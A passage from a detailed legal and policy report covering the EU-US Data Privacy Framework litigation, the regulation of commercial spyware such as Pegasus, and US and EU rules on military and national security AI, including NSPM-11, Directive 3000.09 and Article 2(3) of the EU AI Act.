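Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already challenged the framework in 2023. Schrems's cases had reached the Court of Justice through an Irish court, but Latombe sued the Commission directly. Applicants who do this must normally show that the decision they are challenging affects them directly and individually. The Commission argued that the decision did not affect Latombe in this way. The EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled on the merits without settling that question, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains.

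The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It considered the Data Protection Review Court independent enough, given the limits on dismissing its judges and the ban on interfering with their work. It also held that bulk collection does not need prior approval if judges can review it afterwards. The General Court assessed the framework as it stood when the Commission adopted it in July 2023, so the later dismissals at the oversight board could not affect the result. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend or repeal its decision if protection deteriorates.

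Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The appeal has four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- The review court is not a tribunal "established by law", because an executive order and the Attorney General's rules created it.
- American agencies need no independent approval before they collect data in bulk.
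- The President can secretly change the purposes of bulk collection.

By November 2026 the Court had not ruled. Microsoft had joined the case on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). One of the Court's advocates general may give an opinion before judgment, but it would be a poor guide to the result. In such cases the judges have sometimes done the opposite of what the advocate general proposed, according to the data transfer expert Joe Jones, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum. Schrems is preparing a separate challenge based on *Slaughter*.

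If Latombe wins on the first two grounds, a new American statute could in principle repair the framework. A win on the third would be harder to fix, because the United States would have to get independent approval for foreign intelligence collection that has never needed it. Companies would also find it hard to return to standard contractual clauses. Klingvall stressed that the clauses remain valid after *Slaughter*, but exporters who use them must assess American surveillance law, and a judgment against that law would make a favourable assessment very difficult.

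### Does Europe hold America to a higher standard?

American officials and scholars have long objected that the EU demands safeguards from Washington that it does not demand from its own members. The objection is strongest for surveillance that a state carries out itself, such as tapping a cable with its own equipment. The Court of Justice will not normally review such surveillance by a French intelligence service, but it counts the same surveillance by the NSA against the United States. France also still requires phone companies to keep everyone's communications data, but other EU countries can send data there without an adequacy decision because data moves freely within the EU.

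Defenders of the EU's Court of Justice respond that it has applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to national data retention laws since 2016. In October 2020 it also applied the Charter to orders that governments give companies on national security grounds, ruling against Britain, France and Belgium. Defenders also point out that surveillance outside the Court's reach is still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a person in Sweden can take the Swedish government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Europeans have no comparable outside court in which to sue the United States.

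The second answer covers much of the gap but not all of it. The Strasbourg court accepts bulk interception in principle, and Britain lost *Big Brother Watch* without having to stop the practice. Such a judgment does not take away European companies' right to send data to another EU country, whereas American companies have twice lost the transfer scheme they depended on. On one point, however, the General Court has asked less of the United States than Strasbourg asks of European states. *Big Brother Watch* requires an independent body to authorise bulk interception before it starts, but the General Court accepted review afterwards in *Latombe*.

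## Commercial spyware: private suppliers to exempt customers

The companies that lost Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield sold services such as email and cloud storage, and American agencies could demand data that those companies already held. Spyware companies sell surveillance tools, mainly to intelligence services and police forces, which can often rely on a national security exemption. Whether the supplier is also protected has depended on which law it broke and who took it to court.

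### What spyware does and who sells it

The best-known commercial spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Spyware exploits flaws in a phone's software to take control without the owner noticing. It can then record calls, switch on the microphone, copy messages and track the phone's location, as the media researcher Jan Erik Kermer explains in *How far does Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act go*. Encryption in transit does not help, because the spyware reads messages on the phone itself. Some attacks require the target to tap a link, but Pegasus can also infect a phone without any action by its owner, in a "zero-click" attack.

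Governments have a good reason to want spyware, because a phone company cannot hand over the content of messages it cannot decrypt. Hacking one suspect's phone also leaves everyone else's encryption in place, whereas Britain's notice to Apple led the company to withdraw a security feature from all its British customers. But spyware works only while the flaws it uses remain unfixed, and other attackers can use the same flaws. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with ten other organisations in an American court case against NSO, cites a 2024 report that Google had caught Russian hackers reusing attack methods from NSO and another spyware company, Intellexa.

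Export licences were supposed to keep these tools away from governments that would abuse them. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's sales, and the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires companies to get their national government's permission to export certain surveillance technology. However, while a licensing government can stop a sale, its own interests can influence whether it does. According to *New York Times* reports cited by Access Now, Israeli companies helped Saudi Arabia spy even after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while Israel blocked spyware for Ukraine and Estonia because it feared Russia's reaction.

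European governments have faced similar criticism. ARTICLE 19's *Civil Society Joint Statement on the Use of Surveillance Spyware* (2024) called on them to suspend exports they had authorised in breach of human rights standards. An export licence also controls only who may buy the spyware, not whose phones the buyer hacks.

### What the PEGA inquiry found

In 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, into Pegasus and similar spyware, and the committee adopted its final report on 8 May 2023. According to Techzine's *EU Parliament wants to curb use of spyware*, the committee found that Pegasus in Poland and Hungary had served a wider system for spying on opposition politicians and other critics to keep the ruling parties in power. It described spyware use in Greece as more occasional, for political and financial gain. In Spain, where critics accused the government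 of hacking the phones of Catalan separatists, it asked for a full investigation of 47 cases in which outsiders could not tell who had authorised the hacking.

Euronews (2023) reported that the committee also accused Cyprus of exporting spyware to countries outside the EU. The committee asked Poland and Hungary to restore judicial independence because their governments had dismantled independent oversight. Requiring a judge's approval achieves little if the government controls the judges.

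One member of the inquiry committee told Euronews that no EU member state had really cooperated, and that national interests had tried to delay and even block the committee's work. The committee's rapporteur, Sophie in 't Veld, accused some governments of falsely invoking national security, according to Renew Europe's *Common EU rules needed to stop governments' illegal spying on citizens* (2023).

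The governments' legal position was stronger than this suggests. The EU treaties allow a parliamentary inquiry to examine only breaches of EU law, so a government that classed its hacking as national security could argue that the committee had no authority to ask about it. Disclosing details of targets and tools could also alert suspects still under surveillance. But this risk does not explain all the silence, since a government can usually say which authority approved an operation without revealing how it worked.

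The committee wanted to stop governments from using the term "national security" to shield abuses, and the European Parliament's *Spyware* said the term needed a uniform definition. Agence Europe reported that the committee's draft recommendation no longer proposed a European definition and would only set limits on the concept. According to heise online, the Commission did nothing for more than a year, then drafted a reply warning governments that invoking national security did not give them unlimited power. In the meantime, the EU had adopted a law that could bind governments, at least when they spied on journalists.

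### The security clause in the Media Freedom Act

Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act restricts the use of spyware against journalists. In June 2023, a draft from the Council added a paragraph stating that the article was "without prejudice to the Member States' responsibility for safeguarding national security". In *EU Member States should not use national security as a pretext*, the European Federation of Journalists attributed the paragraph to France and objected that it would turn the protections into "empty shells".

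The paragraph could have worked as a scope exclusion for the whole article, letting a security service hack a reporter's phone without meeting any of the article's conditions. The European Parliament's much stricter version allowed spyware only where the investigation was unrelated to the journalist's work and gave no access to sources. News Media Europe (2023), which represents publishers, supported Parliament's wording as a bare minimum.

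The final text, in the version of the Council of the EU (2024), dropped the French paragraph. It bans states from using spyware on the devices of journalists, their editorial staff and people close to them who might know their sources. The ban has a derogation with these conditions:

- National or EU law must provide for the hacking, and it must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- An overriding public interest must justify it in the particular case, and it must be proportionate.
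- A judge or an independent authority must approve it beforehand, or without undue delay afterwards in urgent cases.
- The state must be investigating the person for a serious crime. The maximum sentence must be at least three years for offences on an existing EU list, such as terrorism, and at least five years for others.
- A less intrusive measure, such as a search, must not be enough to get the information.

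National security is not among the permitted purposes. A security service that does not suspect a reporter of a crime therefore cannot use the derogation to read the reporter's messages and identify a source. But the article's last paragraph adds that member states' responsibilities under the EU treaties "are respected", and the Act's introduction refers specifically to the treaty article that makes national security their sole responsibility. Kermer reports concerns among members of the European Parliament that this indirectly introduced the French exclusion.

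Their concern is reasonable, although the wording is much weaker than in the French draft. The wording can simply mean that the Act does not change the treaties, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. But the Court's best-known rulings on this concerned duties that states impose on private phone companies, and an agency that uses Pegasus can hack a phone directly, without ordering a phone company to do anything. On the other hand, Article 4 directly restricts states, whereas the directive in those cases regulated how companies handle data. The existing case law therefore does not settle the matter.

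Kermer also thinks that the article may not cover a government that pays a private company to do the hacking. Parliament's version would have extended the ban to private entities and prohibited states from commissioning others to use spyware. The final text leaves the question to the courts, which could still treat a contractor's hacking as the state's own, since otherwise any government could avoid the ban by hiring a company.

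Article 4 has applied in all EU countries since 8 August 2025. On that day, the press freedom coalition Media Freedom Rapid Response (2025) described national progress on the Act as "seriously lacking". Because the Act is an EU regulation, journalists can rely on it in court even if their government has done nothing to implement it, but they first have to discover that someone hacked their phone. Hungary, one of the countries PEGA criticised most strongly, has asked the Court of Justice to annul parts of the Act, arguing that the EU had no power to pass it. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the campaign group Liberties (2026) published its observations.

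### WhatsApp v. NSO

The most successful action against a spyware supplier began in California in 2019, when WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO. They alleged that NSO had sent Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 devices, in breach of California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. WhatsApp had found the attacks on its own service, so it did not have to guess whom a secret programme had targeted, the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.

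NSO's first defence was that it shared its customers' immunity. American courts generally cannot hear claims against foreign states over their acts as governments, and an older judge-made doctrine protects foreign officials for their official acts. NSO argued that this doctrine should also protect a private company acting as a foreign government's agent. The argument has some logic, because a government that hacks phones with its own staff and software keeps its immunity, and a lawsuit against its contractor can expose the same secrets as one against the government.

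The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously rejected NSO's immunity defence in November 2021. Judge Danielle Forrest's opinion in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021) held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act governs all immunity claims by organisations, though not those by individuals. The Act protects foreign states and their agencies, including some state-owned companies. NSO was a private company, so it had no immunity under the Act, and the judges could not grant it any under the older doctrine. In words quoted by Courthouse News, NSO "is not itself a sovereign" but a company that sells to several of them.

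NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act ruled out immunity for every private agent of a foreign government. WhatsApp (2022) answered that Congress had allowed only state-owned entities to claim immunity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, leaving the ruling in place. The appeals court did not need to consider why the customers wanted the phones hacked, so a company that helped only with genuine terrorism investigations would also have lost on this point.

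In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled NSO liable. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October, Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and reduced it to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported. The final judgment came to $4,447,190.

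The injunction that came with the reduced award was a greater threat to NSO. According to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025), the order bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, developing software that interacts with the service or collecting data from it, unless WhatsApp agrees. In a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO had warned the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business". NSO appealed in November 2025, and in December Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when Access Now and its partners filed their brief in support of WhatsApp.

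Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. Its evidence was that one of its security engineers had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta did not explain exactly how the engineer had made the connection, because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. Hamilton refused on 16 October, ruling that WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

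The judge had a fair point, since NSO could hardly answer an accusation without examining its basis. But the ruling means a victim may have to choose between proving a violation and keeping its defences secret. Apple had already dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information. WhatsApp's case had no equivalent of the security-cleared lawyers who examine secret files in British and American surveillance complaints.

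### The American blacklist and the 2023 order

The US government used national security as a reason to act against NSO. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. A month later Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack State Department phones. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments.

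The order did not cover tools that agencies built themselves, and it allowed agencies to buy commercial spyware for testing and research. The FBI had tested Pegasus before the order but said it had never used Pegasus in an investigation. Because the order regulated the government as a buyer, it could affect a foreign supplier's business even if no court had jurisdiction over that supplier. But a later president could revoke the order.

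NSO has tried to improve its standing in Washington. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had tried and failed to get off the blacklist, and in October NSO confirmed that American investors had acquired it. It was still blacklisted after the sale, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), published that June. Access Now argues in its brief that any benefit the US government might get from NSO is "incidental and unreliable".

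### How far the law reached the supplier

NSO lost in California because the anti-hacking laws applied to it and its work for foreign governments gave it no immunity. None of its government customers was a defendant, so the court did not have to judge their security policies. WhatsApp could also afford years of litigation and had technical evidence that most individual victims would never have.

Investigators in Europe had more trouble. PEGA could criticise governments but could not make them answer, and the ban in Article 4 of the Media Freedom Act applies to states, not their suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act may entirely exempt spyware developed exclusively for national security. A supplier's home government can also protect it. Amnesty International accused Israel in 2024 of trying to suppress revelations in the WhatsApp case, and *El País* reported in January 2026 that Israel had blocked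 a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus.

An American company that supplies American agencies would be in a much stronger position than NSO, which matters for AI developers with military contracts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and law enforcement activity by American agencies, and a contractor working under their authority could try to rely on that exemption. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected military suppliers from some claims over defective designs. This protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Congress can go further, as it did in 2008 when it protected phone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance. If a lawsuit threatened to expose an American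 programme, the US government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which was not available to NSO's foreign customers.

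## American national security systems: from computer security law to the 2026 AI memorandum

When an American agency buys software, the rules that apply depend largely on whether the software becomes part of a national security system. Congress wrote the core of the definition of a national security system in 1981 to decide which computers the Pentagon could buy without another agency's approval. The definition now also determines which government AI systems are exempt from the civilian rules on testing, impact assessment and public disclosure.

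### From buying computers to securing them

Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, controlled how federal agencies bought computers. The Warner Amendment of 1981, named after Senator John Warner, freed the Defense Department from this control when it bought equipment for any of five purposes:

- intelligence activities
- making or breaking codes for national security
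- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- anything else critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions

The last category could have covered almost every Pentagon computer system, since even payroll helps sustain military operations. Congress therefore excluded routine administrative and business uses, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

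The Warner Amendment concerned only purchasing. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the NSA a leading role in protecting computers across the government, including civilian ones. The directive covered classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. In 1986 the National Security Adviser, John Poindexter, broadened "sensitive" to include information affecting many other government interests, including economic ones. Intelligence officials also visited commercial database companies to ask about foreigners' use of unclassified material.

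The administration had grounds for concern because the Soviet Union was collecting American technical data, and the NSA knew more about computer security than any civilian agency. But many members of Congress did not want a secretive military agency to set the rules for civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave that job to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the NSA as a technical adviser. Systems under the Warner Amendment stayed outside the Act. The boundary therefore kept civilian standards out of military systems and limited the NSA's authority over civilian ones.

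In 1996 the Clinger-Cohen Act abolished the Brooks Act's purchasing controls but kept the five categories, which became the definition of a "national security system" for the whole federal government. The Act exempted these systems from most of its rules on managing information technology, although agencies still had to follow some rules as far as practicable, such as those on planning investments.

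The federal information security acts of 2002 and 2014 reused the definition and widened it to include systems that a contractor runs for an agency, and any system that an agency always protects under the procedures for classified information. The second addition matters most for AI because the exclusion for payroll and similar uses applies only to the fifth category. A commercial chatbot on a classified network can therefore count as part of a national security system even if staff use it to draft leave requests.

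National security systems must still follow security rules under these acts, but the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads oversee them instead of civilian officials. The agency that owns a system normally decides whether it meets the definition, using a NIST guideline.

### The definition enters AI policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The order left AI in national security systems to a later memorandum. The White House budget office issued the civilian rules, known as M-24-10, in March 2024. Agencies had to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, assess its impact and monitor it. They also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses. These rules did not cover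 AI that formed part of a national security system, and some of them did not apply to the intelligence agencies at all.

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum put more weight on adopting AI quickly, but it still required tests, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. It also kept the same exemption for national security systems, even though the two administrations had very different views on AI regulation.

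Civil liberties advocates objected that the exemptions covered work inside the United States. By law, the intelligence community includes parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which collect information domestically. If an immigration office used a tool to analyse social media posts, the tool could require testing and an entry in a public inventory. The department's intelligence office could use the same tool without meeting either requirement.

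A practical reason for this is that those offices share classified files with the CIA and the NSA, and separate rules for each user of a shared system would be hard to follow. British ministers made a similar argument for letting police and MI5 process data together under the lighter rules. But shared systems could instead follow the stricter rules.

### The separate regime of October 2024

President Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on national security AI, on 24 October 2024. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counts more than 80 required tasks for agencies. An accompanying framework set out what agencies could do with AI "used as a component of a National Security System", which M-24-10 had exempted.

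1. The framework banned some uses. Agencies could not track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
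2. It allowed "high-impact" uses with safeguards. One example was tracking people in real time by biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act against them. The agency had to weigh risks against benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, have people who had not built it review it, train its operators and keep monitoring it.
3. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard in writing if following it would increase the risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations.
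4. Agencies had to compile a yearly inventory of high-impact uses and report it to the National Security Adviser. The civilian inventories were public, but this one was not.

Several of the bans contained words such as "unlawfully" or "solely", which left agencies considerable room to interpret them. For example, an agency that tracked a protester partly for another reason could argue that the ban did not apply. The safeguards for high-impact uses required more of agencies, but the officials who applied them worked for the same agency as those who could waive them, and no court or outside regulator was involved.

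### What NSPM-11 removed and kept

Shaw predicted in January 2025 that Trump would first remove the provisions on bias and discrimination, but might keep those on testing because they placed no duties on companies. On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded all of NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes fairly close to what Shaw predicted.

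The new memorandum has no category of high-impact uses and requires no inventory of them. It replaces the framework's list of banned uses with three short prohibitions: national security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance prohibition adds little to existing law. The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons or casualty estimates.

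The 2026 memorandum still requires agencies to test and validate AI across all national security work, and it gave senior officials 120 days to submit standard methods. All AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable (so that people can shape its behaviour towards given objectives) and controllable (so that they can monitor and correct it). This requirement applies more broadly than most of the safeguards in the 2024 framework, which were reserved for high-impact uses. However, all four terms concern whether a system performs as its users intend. A system that reliably picked out people for their political views could meet all four requirements, although it might violate one of the three prohibitions.

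NSPM-11 also gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy "should maximize consistency" with the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". This clause could restore much of what NSPM-11 removed, because M-25-21 still requires impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. But the drafters could also decide that these requirements are not appropriate for security agencies.

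The memorandum applies to a "national security enterprise" that is broader than the old definition. It includes the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence community, agencies that use national security systems, and agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", which the memorandum does not define. Whether an agency's AI is exempt from the civilian rules still depends on the 1981 categories and their later additions, not on whether the agency belongs to this group. But the memorandum's demands on AI suppliers apply across the group, including to suppliers of agencies that may have no national security systems.

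### New demands on suppliers

Agencies must now ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the government could approve disabling a system or only modifying one, but the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* applies the approval exception to both.

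This rule followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over contractual limits on military use. The military has a strong reason for it, because soldiers cannot rely on software that a supplier might switch off during an operation. But a developer may need to withdraw a model that turns out to leak secrets or behave dangerously. Under NSPM-11 the developer would first have to persuade the government, which could delay an urgent fix.

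Officials must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. The memorandum uses the 2014 information security act to identify the responsible official, so a definition that once governed computer purchases now helps determine who can end an AI supplier's contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements as well.

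Under NSPM-11, agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These waivers let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, whereas those under the 2024 framework released it from a safeguard.

### Reasons and objections

The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed the adoption of AI and left the military dependent on single suppliers, while rivals used AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. In the fact sheet, it also accuses NSM-25 of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates". The memorandum gives no example of a project that the old rules delayed. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their tools on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so it cannot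 have completely prevented adoption or the use of several suppliers, though it may have slowed both.

The worry about dependence has support outside the administration. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the government relies on AI infrastructure it does not own and could not replicate, so it has to build trust through contracts, competing suppliers and its own tests. Under Biden, NIST had coordinated voluntary tests of frontier models, and Nguyen says the new approach brings that testing in-house. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that generally favours AI safeguards, also welcomed the memorandum's updated policies and plans for technical staff (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

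EPIC, a digital privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum requires agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so, whereas the 2024 framework listed concrete steps. EPIC also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. Agron Hasbajrami, for example, could challenge the FBI's searches as a permanent resident. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal those protections, but agencies may follow its wording when they write their own rules.

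No one can sue an agency for breaking NSPM-11, because its last clause rules out any enforceable right. Accountability depends on commanders and agency heads. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who writes alongside Nguyen, warns that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that parts of the administration feel bound by rules Congress sets. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance, since the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful.

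Internal oversight also needs staff. In October 2026 the GAO reported on the Pentagon's 2022 "responsible AI" plan. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026 and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. A working council meant to coordinate the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

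Officials also acknowledged that some AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Most of the council's gap came while NSM-25 was in force, so stricter written rules did not guarantee that anyone applied them.

### The update of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09 defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

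A person does not have to approve each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person could assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

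The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, mainly to clarify it, according to *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version kept the waiver and left key terms ambiguous. The military has a reason to want flexible wording, because the right amount of human judgment differs between a system that shoots down incoming missiles in seconds and a drone that searches for vehicles over several hours. But flexible wording also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

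NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. There was no public report of a new version by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex to NSPM-11 were also due on 3 September. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the policy, so it is hard to tell from outside whether officials met either deadline.

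The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with its plans for these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs Congress's authorisation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

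Much depends on how a new directive defines an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile itself. That definition could bring a frontier model used for targeting under the senior reviews. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also finds no agreement on what the term means, but would rather update the existing definitions than replace them.

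### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, to demand information about military AI. Basumallik and colleagues trace how its requirements on Directive 3000.09 have grown:

| Fiscal year of the act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
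| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, with the reason and expected duration, within 30 days |

The committees should therefore learn of a new directive even if the public does not. Notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. These duties let Congress object to a waiver, but they do not prevent one.

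The acts contain few direct limits on AI. The 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 2025 act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement has no enforcement mechanism, though it outlasted NSM-25, which had contained a similar rule.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum scores. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. By then, developers will probably have replaced many of the models the Pentagon uses now.

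A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is no longer in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The threshold means the Pentagon doesn't have to assess every small tool, but the number of users is a poor measure of risk, since a targeting system with 50 operators could do more harm than an office chatbot with 50,000 users.

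Another provision of the act requires security standards for contractors that develop or host AI, covering threats such as insiders and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of these standards against how much they would slow AI down. Hegseth had already indicated a preference for speed, writing in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A steering committee on advanced AI, which has no staff or budget of its own from Congress, must also report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how to govern such systems and keep humans in charge of decisions.

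The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and require procedures to identify which human authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Senate version, which a committee had approved by July according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would prescribe the policy in much more detail. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants robust limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

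By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Unlike NSM-25, a statute would bind later presidents. But the Senate text repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the senior reviews when it considers a weapon urgent.

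## The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security AI

Whether the EU AI Act of 2024 covers an AI tool depends on what the tool is for, whereas in American policy, whether the civilian rules apply depends mainly on which government computer system the tool belongs to. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk uses, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security AI from the Act's scope. Where this exclusion applies, nobody has to show that exempting the tool was necessary or proportionate.

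### The wording of Article 2(3)

The exclusion, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, has three parts. The opening clause protects member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. The main clause excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The last clause also excludes systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes, such as an American image analysis system that produces reports for a European army.

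The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so the Act can cover the same software for one user but not for another. The phrase "with or without modification" means an army can use an ordinary commercial product for defence without following the Act.

The word "exclusively" in the exclusion affects sellers and users differently. According to Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, a company that sells a system for both excluded and ordinary purposes must make it comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers facial recognition for both policing and national security. The company has to meet the Act's requirements, but the Act does not apply when an intelligence service buys the product and uses it for national security. The requirements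 would not apply to a product built only for the intelligence service.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers contractors. In another of the Commission's examples, an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live facial recognition and gather intelligence, and the Act does not apply. By the same logic, a defence body is not exempt because of its status alone. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, by Modulos, a company that sells compliance tools, treats a defence ministry's recruitment software as an ordinary high-risk system. The American definition of a national security system similarly excludes payroll and personnel management.

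In its guidelines, the Commission uses the EU Court of Justice's definition of national security, which centres on threats that could seriously destabilise a country. It says that road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify. The Act still covers police work, even when it protects public security, and the work of the EU's police agency Europol and its border agency Frontex. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

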